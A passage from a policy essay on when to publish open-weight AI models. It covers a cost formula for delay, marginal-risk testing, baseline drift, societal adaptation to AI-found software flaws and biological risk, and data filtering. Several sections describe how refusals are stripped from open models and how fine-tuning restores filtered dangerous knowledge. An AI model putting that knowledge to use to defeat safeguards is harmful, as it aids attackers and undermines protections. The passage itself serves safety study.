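Suppose M, once public, adds $r$ of harm a month beyond what people could already do, and $b$ of benefit. A rival will publish an equal model $L$ months from now. If the developer publishes today, the harm runs from today. If it withholds, the harm starts in month $L$. From then on the two futures are the same, so everything after month $L$ cancels out, and the harm that withholding avoids is

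$$D = r \times L$$

Withholding also costs users the benefit for the same months, so its net value is $(r - b)L$.

The lag multiplies both terms, so it affects the size of the answer but not its sign. If $r$ is larger than $b$, withholding is right whether the lag is one month or twelve. The futility claim also weakens the case for publishing. If a rival's release in four months makes withholding M pointless, it makes publishing M nearly as pointless, since users would have an equal model in four months anyway.

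The table assumes a lag of four months and a benefit of $50 million a month. The figures are illustrative.

| Added harm per month | Harm avoided by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | $200 million | −$196 million |
| $100 million | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| $10 billion | $40 billion | $200 million | $39.8 billion |

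A four-month delay is a waste in the top row of the table but worth almost $40 billion in the bottom row. Even if Cloutier and colleagues are right that the lag halves with each era, the value of waiting still rises as long as the harm per month more than doubles each era.

Advocates of openness can fairly object that some costs of withholding don't shrink with the lag. A developer that arrives second may permanently lose the loyalty of people who build on open models. If this fixed cost is $F$, withholding pays only when $(r - b)L$ is more than $F$. With $F$ at $300 million, withholding in the middle row pays only if the lag is at least six months, so a developer facing a four-month lag should publish. In the bottom row, a single day's delay is enough to cover the cost. A short lag is therefore a good argument for publishing models of modest danger, but the argument weakens as the danger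 grows.

The formula can also overstate the value of waiting. If attackers have a fixed list of badly defended hospitals and will hit each one once, a delay moves the attacks from March to July and prevents none of them, unless the hospitals use the time to repair their systems. The formula can understate the value of waiting if it uses only the most likely lag, because that ignores the chance that no rival publishes at all. If there is a 75% chance of an equal model in four months and a 25% chance of none for two years, the most likely delay is four months, but the expected delay is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 24, or nine months.

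#### GPT-2

OpenAI delayed the full release of an early model, GPT-2, which turned out to do little harm. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the model had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In August, before the full release, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They estimated that training it had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing.

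Rivals could build GPT-2's equal, and some published one about six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the formula, $r$ was therefore close to zero, and multiplying it by six months still gives almost nothing. The delay was of some use, since OpenAI and outside partners spent it studying how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes that work.

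OpenAI overestimated the harm from GPT-2, a weak model, and people often cite this as proof that fears about open weights are overblown. But we can't infer $r$ for K3 from GPT-2, because K3 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters and can carry out most of a simulated network attack by itself.

Harm per month can rise while the lag stays the same. In July 2026, when AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, K3 failed every exploit-writing task in its British and American tests. On 29 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch estimated the lag that month at six to seven months. The tests were different, so the two results are not a strict before-and-after comparison.

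### Measuring the added harm

The whole calculation rests on $r$, the harm that M adds. The best-known way to look for it is the marginal-risk procedure of Kapoor and colleagues, and the tests of K3 supply most of what a worked case needs:

- **The threat.** Someone who already has a foothold in a small company's network uses the model to take over the rest without supervision.
- **The risk without M.** Attackers could use GLM-5.2, which got about a third of the way through the simulated attack, or try to evade the filters on a stronger closed model.
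- **The defences without M.** Real companies may have security staff and software that raises alarms. The simulated network had neither.
- **Evidence of added risk.** K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, and once completed the attack.
- **Ease of defending.** Patching and monitoring work against an automated attacker too, though small companies are often slow at both.
- **Assumptions and uncertainty.** The testers made ten attempts on one network, and only a selective set of tests was possible on K3's hosting setup.

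The result is a modest increase in risk to poorly defended networks. This evidence is not enough to estimate the cost in dollars.

Kapoor and colleagues compare M with technology that already exists. A supporter of the futility claim instead compares M with a model that someone is expected to publish later. That comparison is legitimate if it includes the expected publication date, because M's added harm then lasts only until that date. Without a date, one could argue that any release adds no risk, since a better model will always come along.

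#### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published a rare example of a marginal-risk assessment alongside its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined what a capable adversary could do with the larger model after release, once its refusals were removed. They made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the resulting versions with OpenAI's own closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers.

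The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below High, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with the open models, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly but did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish. Epoch's general index is consistent with them. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, five points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had published 11 days earlier.

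Testing the version of a model that an adversary would make, rather than the one the developer ships, is the right approach for open weights, and few developers do it. But the two comparisons use different kinds of standard. The High threshold is a limit on absolute capability that stays fixed unless OpenAI changes it. The best available open model is a baseline that rises with every release, including gpt-oss, so the next developer to publish a model could count gpt-oss as part of that baseline.

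#### Baseline drift

If each open-weight release raises the baseline for judging the next, a series of small increases in capability can add up to a large one. Five open-weight models from Epoch's data illustrate this. The range for each score is Epoch's confidence interval.

| Model | Published | Score | Range | Advance on the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 142.19 | 139.19–148.16 | |
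| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 145.81 | 142.32–152.99 | 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.46 | 143.27–152.46 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.22 | 145.05–154.59 | 1.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44–159.28 | 3.38 |

Each model's range overlaps with the previous model's, so each developer could reasonably have said that its model was hard to tell apart from what people already had. But the ranges of the first and last models don't overlap. In 11 months the floor rose 9.41 points, more than the eight points that separated open models from the closed frontier in early 2026. The index measures general ability, not danger, but a developer who measures danger against the latest open model has the same problem.

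Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 25% over the previous one, starting from $10 million a month. A regulator that approves any release adding less than 30% would approve all ten, and expected harm would reach $93 million a month. The first release adds $2.5 million a month and the tenth adds almost $19 million, although each is a 25% increase.

A regulator could fix the baseline by measuring every new model against the best open model of some chosen date and limiting the total increase since then. That would stop the drift, but it would be unfair to the developer whose model crosses the limit, because the nine earlier models also contributed to the increase. It would also give developers a reason to publish early, while there was still room under the limit.

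## Testing the claim that society adapts

The adaptation claim is that people learn about a danger and protect what it threatens. If they don't, delaying a dangerous model does little good, because attackers can hit the same hospitals as easily in July as in March. Advocates of open weights rely on two versions of the claim, which lead to different release policies.

In the *exposure* version, banks, schools and police forces encounter misuse of a moderately dangerous open model while the damage is still small, so they have filters, laws and habits in place when a stronger model arrives. This is a reason to publish now. In the *buffer* version, defenders watch what the best closed models can do and prepare before open models catch up, which supports waiting to publish. This version gives no support to publishing a frontier model, because that would remove the time defenders need to prepare.

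### Measures that leave the model alone

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone misuses it, the misuse succeeds, and wider damage follows. Withholding weights acts on the second step, while adaptation acts on the last three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

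The paper's example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its secrets. The company can avoid the attack by making staff contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so a buyer can't trust what the thief sells. Measures like these lower the harm curve $h(c)$.

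Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation can make open release safer, but they recommend releasing frontier systems in stages to give society more time. Society has to identify a threat, choose a response, put it in place and check that it works, then start again. This process took decades for smoking, even after people widely understood the harm. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may be permanent.

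Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, named the buffer version in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government that wants to keep terrorists from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, therefore has to police smaller and smaller developers. Toner therefore rejects permanent restriction and proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time before open models match the frontier. She would lengthen it by modestly delaying open releases and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She does not claim that this will be enough if progress is very fast, and she excludes the risk of AI systems themselves taking control.

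In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk. In a later piece for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restricting models buys a few months at most and depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Their precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became standard equipment for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions caused harm, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

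Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its risks can surprise even its developers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that they may be roughly right about jobs but thinks AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. If so, society's record of coping with fuzzers and worms is a poor guide to how well it will adapt to AI.

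Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations need years to buy tools, change how they work and satisfy regulators. They point out that attackers can skip these steps. Defenders often can't, because many of them work in organisations such as hospitals. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, defence will be slow too, which is a problem for their own argument. They also admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government does badly. Their approach would restrict companies less than a ban, but it would require more government action.

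### Defences have to be ready in time

Let $E$ be the months between defenders learning that a capability is coming and a closed model first having it, and let $L$ be the lag before an open model has it too. The adaptation window is

$$A = E + L$$

If a defence against a threat takes $T$ months to put in place, the claim holds for that threat when $T \le A$. For hacking, recent estimates of $L$ range from about four to seven months. $E$ is zero when a capability takes everyone by surprise.

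A developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model on the first day sets $L$ to zero. Unless somebody forecast the capability, defenders start work on the day attackers get the model. The exposure version of the claim allows for this, which is reasonable when early harms are bearable and $T$ is short.

In practice, $T$ varies among defenders, so the share of systems that are safe when the window ends is more informative than any average of $T$.

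### Cybersecurity

Anthropic gave defenders a head start in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not release the model to the public, but gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, they included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop similar models within six to 12 months, which gave defenders a rough idea of how long they had to prepare.

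#### Finding and fixing flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the fixes came slowly. By May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably counts only patched flaws, which leaves out the slowest.

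Anthropic expected many more patches to follow soon, since maintainers by convention get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public record listed 7,349 of them and marked only 217 as fixed, 15 of them since 8 September. The record misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, but that is still only about 1% of the findings.

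How much society needs to adapt depends on how many of these findings are real and serious. If most are, defenders have many holes to fix and little time. If most are trivial or wrong, the danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested. By May, outside security firms had confirmed 90.6% of the serious findings that they and Anthropic had checked. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports, and of the 25 he had judged by early November, he rejected 19 and rated six as low severity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders need to settle the question.

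Checking is slow under either interpretation. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. If it did all those reviews in the six months after launch, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years at the same pace. Anthropic has since offered maintainers a scanner and sent unverified reports to those who asked for them, which shifts the checking to maintainers who were already short of time.

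Owners of code do better at patching it, since they don't need a volunteer to agree to a fix. In three weeks, businesses used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software.

#### Installing the fix

A fix protects nobody until the owner of each computer installs it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* measured this in October and November 2026. PHP2Shell is a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, and its developers fixed it on 21 October. IPinfo compared websites whose hosting company installs updates with websites on cloud servers whose owners install their own, and also followed several other cases:

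| Case | What pushed owners to act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, hosting company installs updates | Nothing, since the host did the work | 96% fixed after two days |
| PHP2Shell, owner installs updates | A published fix | 13% fixed after two days, 23% after two weeks |
| Old security certificates at US universities | A date on which Chrome would stop trusting them | 88% still used them on 21 October, 9% a week later |
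| Supermarket refrigeration controls in France | Attacks on hundreds of shops | 1,324 reachable online before, 131 a month later |
| Java4Shell, a flaw in Java | A published fix | 4% fewer servers reachable after two weeks |

The PHP percentages are minimums because some owners install a fix without changing the version number that IPinfo can see. The Java row counts servers that went offline, so it doesn't measure how many owners patched theirs.

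Older surveys also found slow patching. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, based on data gathered in February 2026.

One case shows how the delays add up. Researchers reported a critical flaw to the software company ServiceNow on 1 April. According to SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*, the company protected the systems it hosts almost at once but took until 13 July, 103 days, to ship a fix to customers who run their own. If those customers were as slow as the median in the Moody's report, half would still have been exposed 190 days after researchers reported the flaw, which is just over six months and close to the top of the range for the lag in hacking.

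Attackers were using the flaw by 17 July, four days after the fix came out. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders face a second, much shorter deadline. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter, based on figures from the security company Rapid7. In the SC Media column *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a researcher describes using Claude Code, with one instance of human help, to build a working attack 51 minutes after a fix was published for Drupal, a popular website system. The researcher estimated that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

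By the autumn, most of this had not yet turned into a wave of AI-run attacks. Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and its intelligence chief, Christiaan Beek, said the explosion in AI-driven discovery had not led to an explosion in exploitation. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Even so, opinion among advocates of openness has shifted a little. After a run of critical disclosures that people called "Black October", Nathan Lambert (2026) titled a piece *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, although he also thought that the strain on emergency responders "seems like the system working".

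#### Who had the head start

Early access helped most where one organisation could find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Mozilla and the large cloud companies could do all three. Schools, small hospitals and local governments mostly can't, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient. Among customers of the security company Detectify, public bodies resolved 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, while makers of consumer goods resolved 46.2%, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026).

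Confidentiality was another obstacle at first. When one company finds a flaw in a component that a thousand companies use, the finding does little to help the other 999 if it must stay confidential. Early agreements restricted what partners could share, and Anthropic relaxed them in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

The buffer version of the claim therefore holds up well for firms that run their software centrally. For everyone else, six more months with a better tool for finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog of fixes.

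### Biology

Vaccines are harder to distribute than software fixes, which cost almost nothing to copy, because they have to be manufactured. In July, Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that he worried sufficiently capable models might quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials. He called defence "a multi-year operational task in the best case" and cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines unusually quickly, within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but making and giving billions of doses took much longer.

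Suppose a biological defence takes 24 months to prepare and open models trail closed ones by six months. Defenders then need 18 months' warning before the first closed model has the dangerous capability. In 2025, Toner thought the warning had already come for one threat, models that help novices make known pathogens, because developers' tests showed their models getting close. She wanted preparations to start at once. Ryan Greenblatt judged the same year that open models could already help amateurs make biological weapons. If both were right, defenders had little time between learning of the threat and open models posing it.

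Some biological defences are quicker, and many don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, and Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and drugs that work against many viruses. Governments can start on all of these without waiting for a particular model, so when they begin matters more than how long the lag is. A government that begins after an open model has the capability still needs another way to prevent an attack while it builds these defences.

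### Small disasters first

The exposure version would still help in biology if the first incidents were small. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that they will be. His argument runs as follows:

1. Before AI makes bioterrorism 1,000 times more effective, it will make it twice as effective.
2. Most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median death toll on Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, so twice as effective might mean an anthrax letter campaign that kills two people and not one.
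3. Governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, after one. He cites the attacks of 11 September, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face incident.
4. So the first small AI-assisted attack will bring a ban long before anyone can wipe out a town.

He concedes one serious objection. Bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that AI may go from the twofold to the thousandfold stage without anyone attempting an attack. This depends on numbers nobody has measured, so the ones below are assumptions.

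An increase from 2 to 1,000 is a factor of 500, or about nine doublings ($\log_2 500 \approx 8.97$). This takes about three years if effectiveness doubles every four months and six if it doubles every eight. If attempts occur independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year, the expected number over $Y$ years is $\lambda Y$ and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda Y}$.

| Attempts | Expected in three years | Chance of at least one | Expected in six years | Chance of at least one |
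|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a decade | 0.3 | 26% | 0.6 | 45% |
| One every two years | 1.5 | 78% | 3 | 95% |
| Two a year | 6 | over 99% | 12 | over 99% |

Alexander's argument works well if there are two attempts a year but badly if there is one a decade. At one a decade (the top row), there is a 74% chance that three years pass without any attempt, and with fast progress the danger grows 500-fold in that time. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", and rare attempts could explain such an absence.

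The first warning may also be a large attack. If attempts occur once every two years on average, the chance that at least one has occurred reaches 50% after about 17 months. By then AI would have made attacks about 36 times as effective if this multiplier doubles every four months, and about eight times as effective if it doubles every eight months.

A warning must also come early enough to act on. Suppose people recognise AI's role in only half the attempts, and a useful response takes two years. In the three-year case, only warnings in the first year count. At one attempt every two years, the chance of a timely, recognised warning falls from 78% to 22% in the three-year case and from 95% to 63% in the six-year case.

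Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts start at one a decade and double in frequency every year, the expected number is about 1 over three years instead of 0.3, and about 9 over six years instead of 0.6. This helps his argument a lot, especially in the slow case. But in the fast case, half of the expected attempts come after month 26, by which time AI help has made attacks about 180 times as effective.

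He also thinks hacking will provoke governments before biology does. Hacking attempts are constant, so there will be warnings, but people may draw narrow lessons from them. After the refrigeration attacks, most of the French systems went offline, but most owners elsewhere acted only after attacks in other European countries three weeks later. Similarly, the prohibitions reported in China's draft export controls do not cover biology.

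Even a quick ban on new releases would leave the published models in circulation. Suppose a government bans new releases one year after a warning that came when models provided twofold help. If effectiveness doubles every four months, people will already have models that provide 16-fold help. If it doubles every eight months, they will have models that provide about sixfold help. A ban in one country also may not stop releases in another.

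The argument only partly helps advocates of openness, because the adaptation Alexander expects is the end of open weights at the frontier. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel see the same prospect, but they want safeguards, standards and stronger defences in place first because one misuse could end openness altogether. Alexander is willing to wait, partly because he thinks a fight for early restrictions would fail and use up political goodwill. That is a political judgement, and a regulator who can already require tests doesn't face the same choice.

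### What would make adaptation fail

#### Sudden jumps

Defenders can't prepare for a capability that nobody saw coming, and a published model can improve without any change to its weights. Toner raises the possibility that new techniques will suddenly make models already in circulation much better hackers. Semgrep, which makes tools for checking code, got results that point in this direction when it tested models on one common type of flaw. SC Media reports that the software around the model, which directs it to the relevant parts of the code, made more difference than the choice of model. In the same report, Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. By late October, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, although that is easier than finding new flaws and exploiting them.

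Testers could catch such jumps by rerunning the same tests on old open models every month with the latest tools. If a model's score rises although its weights haven't changed, defenders have less time than they thought. The same is true if a closed model scores far above forecasters' predictions, because $E$ was then close to zero and only the lag remains.

#### Irreversible harm

Society can learn from a harm only if it can recover from it. A company can restore a stolen database from backups and compensate its customers. No one can restore or compensate people who die in an epidemic, and an outbreak may keep spreading after the attacker is in prison. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptive measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Before a release, an assessor can write down the remedy for each serious threat. If there is none, avoidance and defence have to be in place before the capability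 spreads.

Drills can show whether a planned remedy exists in practice. A power company can practise restarting its grid, and a hospital can practise a week without its records system. Defending systems in a hurry can also cause damage. IPinfo cites the US Director of National Intelligence as saying that patching kept some systems from coming back up during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network in November. If even the agency can't always patch safely at speed, a plan that depends on every hospital patching within three days is unlikely to work.

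#### Nobody in charge of the response

This failure is already visible. IPinfo looked at 265,141 live websites running older versions of PHP and found that only 2.8% moved to a fixed version within two weeks of the PHP2Shell fix, though some others may have installed a fix that IPinfo couldn't detect. IPinfo notes that some cloud servers are forgotten. Rickard Carlsson, Detectify's chief executive, told Help Net Security that in public bodies, the security team often knows what to do but another department owns the system.

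Growing backlogs are the clearest sign that society is not adapting fast enough. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings, while its public record gained 15 fixes. A regulator could track the same two numbers for hospitals or water companies, along with the share of serious flaws older than 90 days. It could also ask each organisation to name the person who may switch off an exposed service at night, before a permanent fix is ready. The SC Media column on the Drupal attack recommends making someone responsible for that period and measuring how long it takes to reduce the risk, as well as how long it takes to patch. An organisation that can't name anyone is unlikely to act within 51 minutes, or within three days.

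## Releasing a smaller, older or filtered model

A developer that wants to give slow defenders more time can still release a smaller model than its best one, or release its best model after a delay. It can also leave dangerous material out of the training data or weaken particular abilities before release. Each option gives up some marginal benefit to reduce marginal risk. Petropoulos and colleagues add that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users, but that would work only until somebody leaked the file, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

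### A smaller model

In August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, its larger closed system. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. At 4 bits per parameter its weights take up 15 gigabytes, so a village practice that could never host Kimi K3 can run Glimmer on site and keep its records in the building.

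Smaller models are usually less capable, as the distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 were. Many customers find them good enough, since they don't buy the best model in any case. But a small model gives customers a weaker alternative to a closed vendor, and it doesn't help researchers study behaviour that appears only in large models.

Alibaba has also chosen this option. It launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 as a paid service without weights. It promised that smaller open-weight models would follow "soon" but gave no sizes, licence or date, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Ding and Anderson report the launch alongside other Chinese companies' moves to limit hacking ability after Beijing proposed export controls. Safety may have played a part, but Alibaba had been withholding flagships since Qwen3-Max in September 2025. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, April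 2026) tied that change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years.

A size limit also becomes a weaker safeguard over time. If the number of parameters needed for any given ability halves every six months, a model of Glimmer's size would match today's K3 after about 39 months, because K3 has 93 times as many parameters and $\log_2 93 \approx 6.5$. If the number halves every three months, it would take about 20 months. Some small, specialised models already raise concerns. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could misuse protein models, which are much smaller than frontier systems, to help design dangerous pathogens. A developer that publishes only small models therefore still has to test what they can do.

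### An older model

Muse Spark began as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported in April 2026 that it ranked fourth on an independent index of general ability. In August Meta promised to open a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and on 15 October it published Muse Spark Open. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* says the open model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing the news site SiliconANGLE, says Meta gave the model extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls.

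By then Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

Because of the delay, Muse Spark Open came out after a model that was better at programming. In Meta's own results, as reported by Arab48, it scored 76.4 on a programming test, while K3, whose weights had been public since July, scored 85. On programming, Muse Spark Open therefore gave attackers and most programmers nothing they couldn't already download. But it was better than K3 at choosing and using tools, and it has less than a third of K3's parameters, so more organisations can run it.

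In the earlier formula, withholding a model for $d$ months is worth $(r - b)d$, where $r$ is the monthly harm it would add and $b$ the monthly benefit. If both stay constant, the developer should either publish at once or wait until a rival publishes an equally capable model. A shorter delay makes sense only if $r$ falls because defenders are using the time. If $r$ starts at $100 million and falls by $10 million a month while $b$ stays at $50 million, the developer should publish after five months. If defenders do nothing, $r$ doesn't fall and the five-month delay achieves much less.

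The release date should therefore depend on what defenders have finished rather than on a fixed number of months. DeepSeek also lists phased release among its options. Delay does little harm to reproducibility if the weights come out by the time the developer retires the hosted version.

### A model trained without dangerous data

Developers who publish weights can't rely on a model's trained refusals. Petropoulos and colleagues count thousands of open-weight models on Hugging Face that users have deliberately "uncensored" by removing the safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves the model with less hidden knowledge for anyone to recover.

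O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. One saw everything, and the others saw filtered text. The filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the main training documents passed without further checks.
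2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the remaining documents and judged which ones to remove.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training set. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version that didn't show the choices together, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

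The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on it. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for someone who already knows how to fine-tune a model. They think good data may be harder to obtain, because the harmless stand-in material and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that a user gave them. A second safeguard helped with that, but no combination withstood every attack. The models were also weak by 2025 standards, and the tests measured only knowledge, which is just part of what an attacker needs.

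#### Larger models

Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering individual words and pieces of words kept more of the neighbouring biology than filtering whole documents, for the same loss of medicine. With this finer filtering, their largest model knew only as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about a 30th.

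These figures can be turned into time. If the slowdown is $S$ and developers multiply their training computing by $g$ each year, a filtered model reaches the knowledge of today's unfiltered one after

$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

years. With $g = 5$, that is 5.5 years for a 7,000-fold slowdown and 2.1 years for a 30-fold one. These are rough figures from models far smaller than K3. The slowdown grew with model size, which would lengthen the time, but better training methods could shorten it.

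Filtered models can know more about the removed subject each year even if the filter appears to become more effective. In *Modular pretraining enables access control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also tested filtering and found that larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered equivalents but still knew more about the removed subject than smaller filtered ones did. A threshold for dangerous capability concerns what a model can do, so a developer can't rely on the widening gap alone.

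#### Putting the knowledge back

Filtered-out knowledge is easier to restore when the removed material is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, their skill at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, compared with 99% for other proteins. But further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance at a modest cost, which rose with model size.

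Developers can also use unlearning, which often reverses the sign of the fine-tuning formula from the opening section so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Applied to a finished model, this mostly hides the knowledge rather than removing it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, instead mixed such steps into a model's original training on filtered data. At 1 billion parameters, attackers needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as they did after filtering alone. The gain is large, but the test used a small model and a harmless subject.

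*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can build durable safeguards when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but that it works less well on narrow topics and on tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts from a few documents to know a science, while it can learn rudeness almost anywhere.

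### A model with some abilities reduced

Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out because programmers use much of it too. Moonshot and Tencent therefore tried to weaken their models' offensive abilities while keeping their other abilities.

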